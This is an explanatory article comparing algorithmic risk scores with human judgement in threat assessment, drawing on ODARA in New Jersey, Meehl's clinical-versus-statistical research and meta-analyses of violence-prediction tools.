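# Algorithmic Risk Scores and Human Judgement in Threat Assessment

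## What is threat assessment, and where does a score enter it?

Threat assessment means deciding whether a person or an event is likely to cause serious harm, and what to do about it. Police officers do it when a woman reports a stalker, judges when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, child protection workers when a school reports bruises, and naval officers when an unidentified aircraft turns towards their ship. Many of these people now see a risk score, which is a number or category that a fixed rule calculates from recorded facts to estimate how likely the harm is.

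Threat assessment began as an organised field with the United States Secret Service, which guards the president. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1997) draws on the agency's study of 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent public figures in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The agency now teaches local police a three-step routine: identify, assess, manage. Its handbook for them, *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), includes an imagined case of a fired employee who blames his former boss for his divorce and talks of having nothing left to lose. He has committed no crime, but his worried family calls the police. A threat assessment unit then gathers information from the man, from people who know him and from records, judges whether he poses a risk of violence, and tries to lower that risk.

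The Secret Service says that threat assessment "is not prediction", meaning that a unit should deal with whatever is pushing a person towards violence instead of guessing who will attack. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a unit with few staff has to decide whom to visit first, and that depends on who it thinks is more likely to do harm. The Los Angeles police unit that the handbook describes, for example, had five detectives carrying cases.

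### Judging one person and screening many

"Threat assessment" refers to two tasks. One is judging a person who has already come to attention, as the fired man did when his family called. The other is screening a large number of people, most of whom nobody has complained about, to find the few who are dangerous.

The tasks differ in their base rate, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs. Hanson, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of police contact for intimate partner violence*, counted the cases handled by three Canadian police services in which a man had assaulted a female partner or threatened to kill her while holding a weapon. They found about 304 per 100,000 men in a year, or 3 in 1,000. The rate is far higher among men who already have a police record for such violence. *Predicting Violence Among Men With a Police Record of Intimate Partner Violence*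 (2022) followed 356 men in New York police records and found a base rate of 35 percent for new partner violence within two years. An officer assessing one of those men is therefore judging a fairly common outcome. Anyone who screened all the men in a city would be looking for 3 in every 1,000, and even a small error rate among the other 997 would produce more false alarms than correct ones.

### One case, step by step

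Suppose a man goes to his former partner's home, holds up a knife and tells her that he will kill her. The tool and rules described below are those that Porrino (2017), then attorney general of New Jersey, prescribed for the state's police and prosecutors in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive 2016-6 v3.0*.

After the arrest, an officer interviews the woman, looks up the man's criminal history and fills in the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), a list of thirteen yes-or-no items that takes about ten minutes. The State of New Jersey's *ODARA Scoring Form* restricts the tool to incidents with physical contact or a credible death threat with a weapon on display, so the man would have no score if he had made his threat by telephone. A threat to kill counts only if he made it during this incident, and the item for an earlier assault on a partner counts only assaults that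 appear in a police report or criminal record. Here the officer marks five items as present: the man threatened to kill; the woman fears that he will assault her again; they have more than one child together; she looks after a child at home, which the form treats as a barrier to getting help; and an old police report records that he once hit her.

His score is therefore 5. By the form's norms, only 6 percent of men with a police report of domestic assault score higher, and over 53 percent of the men in his group assaulted a female partner again within an average of five years. Hanson and colleagues report five-year rates ranging from 7 percent for a score of 0 to 74 percent at the top of the scale. Converted to a yearly rate, even the 7 percent is more than four times the rate for men in general. Whether these percentages hold for the men police meet today is a question of calibration, the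 agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The tool's developers are now replacing the older figures with estimates based on criminal charges over a fixed three-year period, according to Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care's *The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment Training Program*.

Porrino's directive added two thresholds to link scores to actions. At a score of 3 or more, which the directive equated with a 34 percent likelihood of a repeat, it presumed that the officer would apply for a warrant. If a judge grants the warrant, the man goes to the county jail for up to 48 hours. At 5 or more, equated with 53 percent, it presumed that the prosecutor would ask the court to detain him until trial. The statistics do not determine where these thresholds should be. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi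 (2026) call the choice of a threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter", because moving it trades one kind of error for another.

A score of 5 therefore produces a recommendation to seek detention. An assistant prosecutor could overcome either presumption, and a decision that departs from the score's recommendation in this way is an override. The judge made the final decision but did not see the score, because New Jersey's judiciary held that it needed a statute before it could consider ODARA scores. Prosecutors instead gave the judge the relevant facts behind the score.

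The last step is the outcome, whether the man assaults a partner again. If the judge has detained him, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. This gap in the evidence is known as the selective labels problem.

### Three ways of combining the facts

The officer in New Jersey combined what she knew by adding up marks on a form. Without the form, she would have read the file, talked to the woman and reached a conclusion in her head. This method is called clinical, or unstructured, judgement, whatever the assessor's profession. An assessor using it can consider any information, but two officers may draw different conclusions from the same file.

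ODARA is an example of actuarial, or mechanical, prediction, which combines information by a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same prediction. The Department of Justice Canada's *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools* lists it among the most common actuarial tools for partner violence. *A brief actuarial assessment for the prediction of wife assault recidivism* (2004) describes how ODARA's developers took 589 offenders from police records, followed them for almost five years on average, and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to pick thirteen items from a larger pool. They chose items that helped separate the men who assaulted again from those who did not, without asking what causes men to be violent, so a scale for violence can include a count of children. Most risk scores in criminal justice are about this simple. Dyevre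 and Shahvaroughi identified only one system in use that relied on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Structured professional judgement lies between the two. The assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, as on an actuarial form, but decides the final risk rating by judgement instead of adding up the item scores. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), used to assess people who may commit extremist violence, works this way. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found studies of six tools in that field, five of which used structured professional judgement. Specialists had argued that a formula could not be trusted because extremist attacks are too rare and there are too few comparisons with similar people who never attacked.

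That is a reason to distrust a formula, but it isn't evidence for the alternative. Researchers in the 20 reviewed studies never rated people first and then waited to see who turned violent. Where they compared ratings with outcomes, they already knew the outcomes. Researchers also often add up the items of these tools, which practitioners are not supposed to do, so a published accuracy figure may measure how well the checklist works as a formula and give little information about the judgement that is meant to follow it.

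### Counting right and wrong predictions

Measuring how well any of these methods works requires comparing its predictions with outcomes. In a hypothetical group of 100 men with a police record of partner violence, 35 assault a partner again within two years, as in the New York sample. A tool has scored all 100 and flagged everyone above some threshold. The split between flagged and unflagged men is invented for illustration.

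| | Assaulted again | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 (true positives) | 13 (false positives) | 34 |
| Not flagged | 14 (false negatives) | 52 (true negatives) | 66 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of those who did harm whom the tool flagged (21 of 35, or 60 percent). Specificity is the share of those who did no harm whom it did not flag (52 of 65, or 80 percent). Both are calculated from what the men went on to do, which an officer cannot know when she assesses a flagged man. To judge how often a flag is right, she needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who go on to do harm (21 of 34, or 62 percent). This value depends heavily on the base rate.

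Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor guide because a rule of never flagging anybody can also score high. The tool correctly classifies 73 out of 100 men, while that rule would correctly classify about 65. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, the rule is right more than 95 percent of the time.

All of these figures except the base rate also depend on the threshold, so they can change without the tool getting better or worse. If the police lower the threshold, the same tool might catch 28 of the 35 and wrongly flag 26 of the 65. Sensitivity would rise to 80 percent, specificity would fall to 60 percent, and the positive predictive value would drop to 52 percent.

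Researchers therefore often report a measure that does not depend on any threshold, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen man who assaulted again a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ODARA's AUC was 0.77 in the study that produced it. For six tools that courts use before trial, a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so even the best ranked roughly one pair in four the wrong way round.

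The AUC measures only discrimination, which is how well a tool ranks people by risk. Halving every probability the tool gives would not change its AUC, because the people would stay in the same order. An officer therefore cannot work out from an AUC of 0.77 how many of the people a tool flags will do harm.

### Does it predict, does it predict better, does it help?

The score and the officer's judgement are based on different material, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi build their framework on that difference. The tool's prediction, *f(X)*, depends only on the recorded facts, *X*. The human's prediction is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is private information (relevant facts that the person has and the score does not use) and *ε* is noise (irrelevant things that sway the person).

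In the knife case, *X* is the thirteen items. The woman might also tell the officer that the man bought a pistol last week and has talked of killing himself. No item covers guns, and the item on threats excludes threats of suicide, so both facts belong to *U*. The man's sullen manner and the officer's tiredness at the end of a night shift are probably *ε*. The officer experiences both *U* and *ε* as impressions of the case, and she may feel as sure about the sullenness as about the pistol. Porrino's directive required officers to consider relevant facts left out of the state's automated pretrial score, a separate tool that uses court and criminal records. An officer who follows the directive will bring in more *U*, and quite possibly more *ε* as well.

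Dyevre and Shahvaroughi derive three questions from this: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do without it, and whether people decide better when they have it. They compare the sequence to trials of a new drug, which first test basic safety, then compare the drug with a placebo or the best existing treatment, and finally test on a large scale what happens to patients.

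Evidence that a tool predicts does not show that it predicts better than people, because an AUC of 0.7 compares the tool with guessing, not with an officer's judgement. An officer has the same record as the tool, and also has *U*. She may rank the men better than the tool does if her private information is good and she resists the noise, but she will rank them worse if the noise outweighs the information. Only a comparison on the same cases can show which ranks them better.

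Better prediction, in turn, does not guarantee better decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool is right about 75 men in 100, and an officer working alone is right about 65. She now sees the score and departs from it for 30 of the men. Each prediction is a yes or no, so wherever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If she is right about 10 of the 30, she loses 20 correct predictions and gains 10, for a total of 65, the same as without the tool. If she is right about 20 of the 30, the total is 85, better than either could do alone. The result depends on which cases she picks, and that can't be inferred from the tool's accuracy alone. She could also make the opposite mistake and accept the score for the man with the pistol because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence.

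By the same reasoning, a tool that predicts no better than the officer can still help her, provided that it makes mistakes about different men and she can tell when to rely on it. A better prediction may also leave a decision unchanged, because officials consider more than risk. A sentencing judge also considers what the crime deserves and whether the punishment will deter others, and may send a man to prison while accepting that he is unlikely to offend again.

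## Do formulas predict human behaviour better than experts do?

Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1920s, mostly on less serious matters than violence, such as which students will get good grades or which patients will recover. The results are relevant to threat assessment because a college counsellor and a police officer both have to use a set of facts about one person to make a prediction.

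### Meehl's question

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the book that framed this research. He asked whether an expert who combines the facts about a person in her head is right more often than a formula that uses the same facts.

The question is about ways of combining facts, whatever their source. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, recorded as a rating, and an expert can weigh test scores in her head. So better predictions from a formula would not show that tests are better than interviews, or that an expert's observations are worthless.

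Practitioners often replied that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, accept this for research, where experience with patients can suggest an idea that researchers then test statistically. But a parole board deciding about one prisoner cannot follow both methods if the formula rates him a good risk and the psychiatrist rates him a bad one.

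### The early comparisons

The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of comes from the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts, including the type of crime, the man's age and his number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. Extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* give the results for two prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions about parole. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, slightly better than the 76 percent for Burgess's count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

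Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota, published in 1943, helps answer the objection that experts in such studies lack information they would normally have. A clerk predicted each student's grades from two numbers, high school rank and a college aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, several further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview with the student. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with actual grades and the clerk's 0.70. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. (A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are useless for ranking people, and 1 means that they match the outcomes perfectly.) Meehl called the difference insignificant in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later called the result for men significant. The earlier reading is safer because the sample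 included only 73 men, but on either reading the extra information gave the counsellors no measurable advantage over the clerk.

The widest gap came from Wittman's 1941 study of patients with schizophrenia who were about to receive electroshock therapy. Her scale had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' impressions from their ordinary work, and she used her judgement of earlier research to set the weights. Grove and Meehl reproduce the percentage of correct predictions for each of five outcomes, from full remission to no improvement. Averaged over all 343 patients, these come to about 81 percent for the scale and 45 percent for the psychiatric staff. The staff probably had an advantage, because the people who judged the outcomes may have known the staff's predictions.

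Another study in Meehl's book separates collecting facts from combining them especially clearly. Skilled readers of case files rated several specific factors from a client's first interview, and a crude index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions were no better than chance, and they did not agree with one another. They could evidently recognise the relevant features of a case but failed to combine them into an accurate prediction.

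Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies comparing formulas with clinicians, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. A critic found a statistical error in the exception, and Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie.

He was careful about how much this proved. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and they often did not record how skilled the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested an equation on the same people they had used to build it, which makes the equation look more accurate than it is because it partly fits chance patterns in that group. But more than half of the formulas that combined several facts used weights chosen by judgement or another crude method, so better formulas might have done better still.

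### What the larger reviews found

In 1989 Meehl returned to the subject with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, an article in *Science*. By then researchers had published nearly 100 comparisons, with much the same result. The three wrote that in a fair test both methods should use the same data, and researchers should try the formula on new cases before crediting it with any accuracy.

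William Grove led a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Grove and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000. They found 136 studies of health or human behaviour that compared the accuracy of clinicians and formulas on the same people. In most of these studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had information the clinicians lacked. The team took the median difference within each study so that studies with many comparisons wouldn't dominate the results.

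A study counted as a win only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, for example 60 percent correct against 50 percent. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and 64 were roughly ties. In the full report, formulas had an average advantage of about 10 percent. The team may have made formulas look better by leaving out studies that reported no significant difference without giving the figures, since most of those would presumably have been ties. But missing ties cannot explain the 64 to 8 split among the studies with a clear winner, because equally good methods should have won about 36 each.

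The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formula had nothing obvious in common, such as a subject or profession. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians excel, and they called the result disappointing. They attribute the eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Clinicians' years of experience and education made little or no difference to how they fared against the formula.

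*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years of research. Formulas were somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes. The size of the advantage depended on what people were predicting, the type of formula and how much information the clinicians had.

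The gaps between formulas and experts were larger in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and what later happened.

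| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For these figures, Kuncel and colleagues assumed that an organisation keeps refining its formula as results come in. They also made a stricter estimate, for a formula built on one group and applied unchanged to the next. On that estimate, formulas lost their advantage over experts for two of the five outcomes, though experts did not predict either one better.

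### Is the margin large enough to matter?

Nearly half of Grove's studies were ties, and an average advantage of 10 percent is modest, so a sceptic could conclude that the choice of method hardly matters. Grove and Meehl answer that a tie should count for the formula because the formula is usually cheaper. That argument works for parole files, which a clerk can score in minutes. It is weaker in threat assessment, where an officer has to interview the victim either way, so the formula saves less time.

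Small differences in accuracy add up over many decisions. Suppose an employer compares two random applicants and picks the one with the better prediction. If predictions and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the employer picks the better worker in about 65 pairs out of 100 with a correlation of 0.44, and in about 59 with a correlation of 0.28. Nobody would notice the difference after a handful of hires, but a police service that ranks thousands of reports a year would get many more of them in the right order. Formulas can still perform poorly at tasks where they beat experts, since even a correlation of 0.44 leaves the employer picking the worse worker in about 35 pairs out of 100.

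### Why consistency helps

Researchers use the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised in the 1950s, to measure how much a formula's consistency improves its predictions. They collect many predictions by one expert and use regression to estimate how much weight she gives each fact on average. This produces a formula that imitates her. They then fit a second formula to the actual outcomes to find the weights that best predict them from the same facts.

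The expert's accuracy then depends on four quantities:

*accuracy* = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

Here *Re* is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the outcome, and *G* measures how closely the expert's average weights match the best ones. *Rs* is her consistency, or how closely her predictions follow her own average weights. *C* measures whether her departures from those weights reflect real insight. It is above zero if she moves a man up the list because of something the formula leaves out and tends to be right when she does.

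If *Re* is 0.5, *G* is 0.8, *Rs* is 0.7 and *C* is zero, the expert's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.28. The formula that imitates her applies the same imperfect weights every time, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. To match it, she would need a *C* of about 0.19. Kuncel and colleagues cite a review of lens model studies that found *C* is typically zero or very small. Some departures from the formula are surely insights, such as predicting that a man who has just broken his leg won't go to the cinema, but they seem to be too rare, or too mixed up with mistakes, to raise an expert's overall accuracy much.

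In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, using the patients' answers to a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. He then built a model of each clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31. Even this small gain is striking, because Goldberg had fitted the models only to the clinicians' judgements and never to the diagnoses. Kuncel and colleagues report that later research has consistently found the same result.

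### Why the exact weights matter less

The best formula in the example reached 0.50 because its weights were also better than the expert's. People tend to give too much weight to whatever stands out. Regression can correct this by estimating, from hundreds of known outcomes, how much each fact adds to the prediction once the others are taken into account.

Yet even quite crude weights can work. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes examined formulas whose weights nobody had optimised, including unit-weighted models, in which every fact counts equally. The user of a unit-weighted model only has to choose relevant facts, put them on a common scale and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Burgess's count of 21 facts worked this way, and so does ODARA, the checklist in the New Jersey example.

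An invented example with four men shows how a formula that weights every factor equally can beat an expert who knows the true weights. Each man is rated from 0 to 2 on earlier assaults, on threats and on drinking. Each assault point actually adds 3 to his risk, each threat point adds 2 and each drinking point adds 1. The expert knows this but doesn't always apply it. Man A is calm and polite, so she counts each of his assault points as 1 instead of 3. Man C tells a vivid story about a drunken evening, and she counts his drinking point as 4 instead of 1.

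| Man | Assaults | Threats | Drinking | True risk | Equal weights | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The four men form six pairs. Equal weights put five pairs in the right order and reverse only A and B. The expert orders three pairs correctly, ties B with C, and places the most dangerous man, A, below both of them. If she had used her own weights for everyone, she would have ordered all six pairs correctly.

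The result does not depend on picking convenient cases. Suppose three facts are unrelated to each other and correlate 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with violence. The best weights give a correlation of 0.54 (the square root of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Equal weights give 0.52 (the sum of the three correlations divided by the square root of 3). An expert with perfect weights but a consistency of 0.8 reaches only 0.43. Without private insight, she would need a consistency above 0.96 to beat equal weights.

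Estimating weights is still worthwhile when there are enough data. Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas beat clinicians by a larger margin than simple sums did. But the fact that equal weights work well helps answer the objection that a formula goes out of date when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that moderate changes in the true weights do little damage unless a fact that used to raise the prediction starts to lower it, and they know of no such case in hiring. The formula should therefore still rank people well, though its scores may no longer be calibrated.

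The other objection is that some outcomes are too rare to supply the data for a formula. Specialists have argued this about extremist attacks. Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from published research or from the pooled opinion of several experts, as Wittman did in 1941. This would make assessors consistent, but without outcomes to compare with the predictions, nobody could check whether the experts had chosen the right facts.

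### What interviews add

Many practitioners would say the comparison is fair only when the expert meets the person. In a study by Melton in Meehl's book, 14 counsellors, all graduate students in psychology, predicted the grades of 543 new college students straight after interviewing them for 45 minutes to an hour. A formula with two variables, again a test score and high school rank, made significantly smaller errors on average. Eleven counsellors did worse than the formula, and the other three did better by margins small enough to be luck.

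Grove's full meta-analysis also found that clinicians fared relatively worse against formulas when the information included a clinical interview. An interview can reveal important facts, but it also exposes the interviewer to charm, nervousness and other cues that may have nothing to do with the outcome. A formula includes such cues only if someone has made them items. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that a candidate's demeanour may sway assessors, but they leave the question to future research.

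Interviews are still needed. The woman in the New Jersey example is the only source for several items on the officer's form, including whether she fears another assault. The evidence suggests that interviewers should record specific answers or ratings and let a formula combine them with the other information.

Some defenders of clinical judgement argue that formulas should be compared with the best clinician, not the average one. Meehl thought that even this standard would change the overall results little. He also pointed out that in any group of equally mediocre guessers, someone will have the best record by luck. An agency that wants to rely on its best assessor therefore has to show that the same person does best again on new cases.

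### Why experience teaches so little

Experience can improve judgement only if people find out when they were wrong. Researchers build a formula by matching facts about each case in the sample with its recorded outcome. A clinician often learns what happened to only some of her patients, and remembers some of those better than others.

Feedback alone may not close the gap. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a simple rule that Goldberg derived for the same 861 patients. It added three scores from the questionnaire, subtracted two others and compared the result with a cut-off. The rule was right for 70 percent of patients, while the clinicians averaged 62 percent and the best of them reached 67. Researchers then trained judges on 300 other profiles, with the correct diagnosis printed on the back of each. After about 4,000 practice judgements, none of the judges matched the rule. When the facts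 are only weakly linked to the outcome, even sound judgements often turn out wrong, so it is hard to tell whether an error came from poor reasoning or chance.

Feeling certain also does little to help experts pick out their good predictions. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians had rated their confidence in judgements about diagnosis, violence risk and similar matters. Confidence and accuracy correlated at only 0.15. The reviewers considered this better than earlier scholars had assumed, but an officer who overrides a score whenever she feels sure would still be relying on a weak signal.

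### When experts can be trusted

Experts are very good at some things. A chess master can find a strong move in seconds, and experienced fire commanders often know what to do in a burning building without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why their views of expertise differed so much, and agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues.

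They also explained that formulas should have the greatest advantage in two kinds of environment. When regularities are weak, people struggle to detect the patterns and apply them consistently. When the environment is extremely predictable, a person can do nearly as well as a machine but occasionally stops paying attention.

Threat assessment mostly belongs in the first group. ODARA ranks men better than chance, so there are regularities, but they are weak enough that many men with high scores never assault a partner again. The second condition is almost entirely missing. A new assault may come years after the assessment, and the victim may not report it. If a man is detained, nobody finds out whether he would have attacked. If the police visit him regularly and nothing happens, they can't tell whether they prevented an attack or were wrong about him. For attacks on public figures, there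 may be almost no cases to learn from, since the Secret Service's study found fewer than two attackers or near-attackers a year in the whole country.

Kahneman and Klein add that a professional can have skill in one part of a job and none in another. An officer who talks to an angry man on his doorstep sees within seconds whether her words have calmed him, and after hundreds of such conversations she may be very good at calming people. She gets no comparable practice at predicting what he will do next year.

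## Do scores beat human judgement in predicting violence?

Most studies that compared formulas with experts were about grades, job performance or mental illness. Violence is harder to study, because victims often don't report it and many of the people who seem most dangerous are in custody. Formulas that beat experts at predicting grades may therefore not beat them at predicting violence.

In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) found nine systematic reviews on the question, none of which had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Many researchers nevertheless thought the question was settled. Six of the reviews concluded that structured predictions were more accurate, and the other three drew no conclusion about it. Of the six meta-analyses among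 the nine reviews, four covered statistical models that researchers had built purely for research. The other two covered tools in actual use, but took the tools' accuracy from one group of studies and the clinicians' accuracy from another. Such a comparison would favour the tools if the clinicians had judged similar patients on a single secure ward while the tools were used to rank a mixed group of offenders, because differences in risk are easier to detect in a mixed group.

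The studies behind the reviews were weak too. Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 of them, with 11,174 participants, and rated 89 percent at high risk of bias. About two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 15 studies used a clinician's explicit judgement of risk. In 19 others, the researchers inferred the judgement from a legal decision, for example by treating a recommendation to release a patient as a prediction that he was safe. But a psychiatrist may recommend release because treatment is complete, while still thinking the patient fairly dangerous. If the patient then attacks someone, the researchers wrongly count the recommendation as a failed prediction.

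Other flaws favoured the formulas. Researchers had typically not tested their statistical models on new people. They also filled in all the structured ratings themselves, while most of the clinicians made decisions in their ordinary work. A few flaws helped the clinicians. In four studies, they had the results of standardised psychological tests, so their judgement was not really unaided.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the United States Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness. It relied on early research, which the psychologist John Monahan had summarised by estimating that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most one-third of the time. The Court rejected the argument. Monahan's figure is better than it sounds, because if 10 patients in 100 become violent, picking patients at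 random would be right only a tenth of the time. In a 1994 reanalysis, the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman found that clinicians could tell violent from non-violent patients somewhat better than chance, though formulas still did better.

### The direct comparisons

In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments?*, the same research group (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that the older reviews lacked, pooling only studies that directly compared a tool with unstructured judgement. They registered their plan in advance and found 31 such studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violence, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgement did. The advantage remained when the team accounted for the studies' risk of bias, and held across different populations,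 settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

This is much better evidence than the older reviews, and it answers the main objection to them. Because the finding is about total scores, it supports using a checklist as a formula more strongly than it supports a final rating that an assessor reaches by judgement.

A statistically significant advantage can still be small. In the older meta-analyses, six of the seven estimates for unstructured judgement fell in the range that Viljoen and colleagues class as small (AUCs of 0.56 to 0.64). Recent reviews of well-known tools mostly report pooled AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72. A tool might therefore rank about 5 to 10 more pairs in every 100 correctly than a clinician would. This gap is only approximate because the figures come from different studies of different people.

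### How accurate the tools are

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. For its main estimates, it pooled only studies that had at least 100 patients and were independent of the tool's developers.

A separate review of police tools, *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage for health and crime outcomes* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025), found 29 studies of 28 tools, with 256,125 participants. Most of the studies were about partner violence.

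| Tool | What it predicts | Pooled AUC (95% interval) | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10, the ten items on personal history in the HCR-20 | Violent reoffending after discharge | 0.72 (0.65 to 0.79) | Ogonah and colleagues |
| HCR-20 version 2, a structured professional judgement tool | Violent reoffending after discharge | 0.69 (0.65 to 0.72) | Ogonah and colleagues |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial tool | Violent reoffending after discharge | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.75) | Ogonah and colleagues |
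| Static-99, an actuarial tool for sexual offenders | Violent reoffending after discharge | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.73) | Ogonah and colleagues |
| Police tools for partner violence | Partner violence | 0.64 (0.62 to 0.66) | Ryland and colleagues |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the hospital tools means little. Still, the ten history items alone did at least as well as the full HCR-20, which also covers the patient's present state and future circumstances. The VRAG's developers released a revised version in 2013, and 15 studies of it give a similar figure for violence, 0.72. In the two of those studies that looked at violence inside institutions, the revised tool did not predict it. So a tool that ranks people reasonably well for the years after release may be useless to a nurse who wants to know which patient will hit someone this week.

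Burghart, one of the review's two lead authors, reports in his summary, *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, that the average AUC was 0.67 across all the outcomes police tools try to predict. He calls this poor to moderate and concludes that the evidence does not support routine police use of most existing tools. Some newer tools, developed with larger samples and better methods, performed better.

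ODARA's original AUC of 0.77 is well above the average of 0.64 for partner violence tools. Suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width among men who assault again and men who do not, and that the police set the threshold to flag half of those who will assault again. They would also flag about 15 in every 100 of the men who will not if the AUC is 0.77, and about 31 if it is 0.64.

Tools of this quality are more useful for identifying people who are probably safe than people who are dangerous. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites Seena Fazel and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 73 samples. Of the people whom violence tools classed as high risk, 41 percent went on to commit a violent offence, while 91 percent of those classed as low risk did not. Both percentages depend on how common violence was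 in those samples, so neither would apply to a population where violence is much rarer.

The figures in the table are also less reliable than they look. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of their 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical analysis. In 47 of the studies, the outcome was a new recorded offence, so if a patient rated low risk beat his brother and nobody called the police, the prediction counted as correct. Only one study reported calibration. Across all the studies of violent reoffending, including small ones and those by tool developers, AUCs ranged from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86.

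### Extremist violence

The best reported results come from the field with the weakest evidence. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues pooled studies of the TRAP-18 protocol and found a correlation of 0.62 between its ratings and violence. If half the people in a study were attackers, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.87, far above any in the table.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers already knew who had attacked. Someone who reads a diary knowing that its writer became a gunman will find more signs of fixation or last-resort thinking than someone reading the diary of a man who has not attacked anyone. Journalists and investigators also find far more information about attackers than about people who never attacked, and nearly all of the samples came from such public material. Results also varied widely between studies, and the average study in the review had only 58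 participants.

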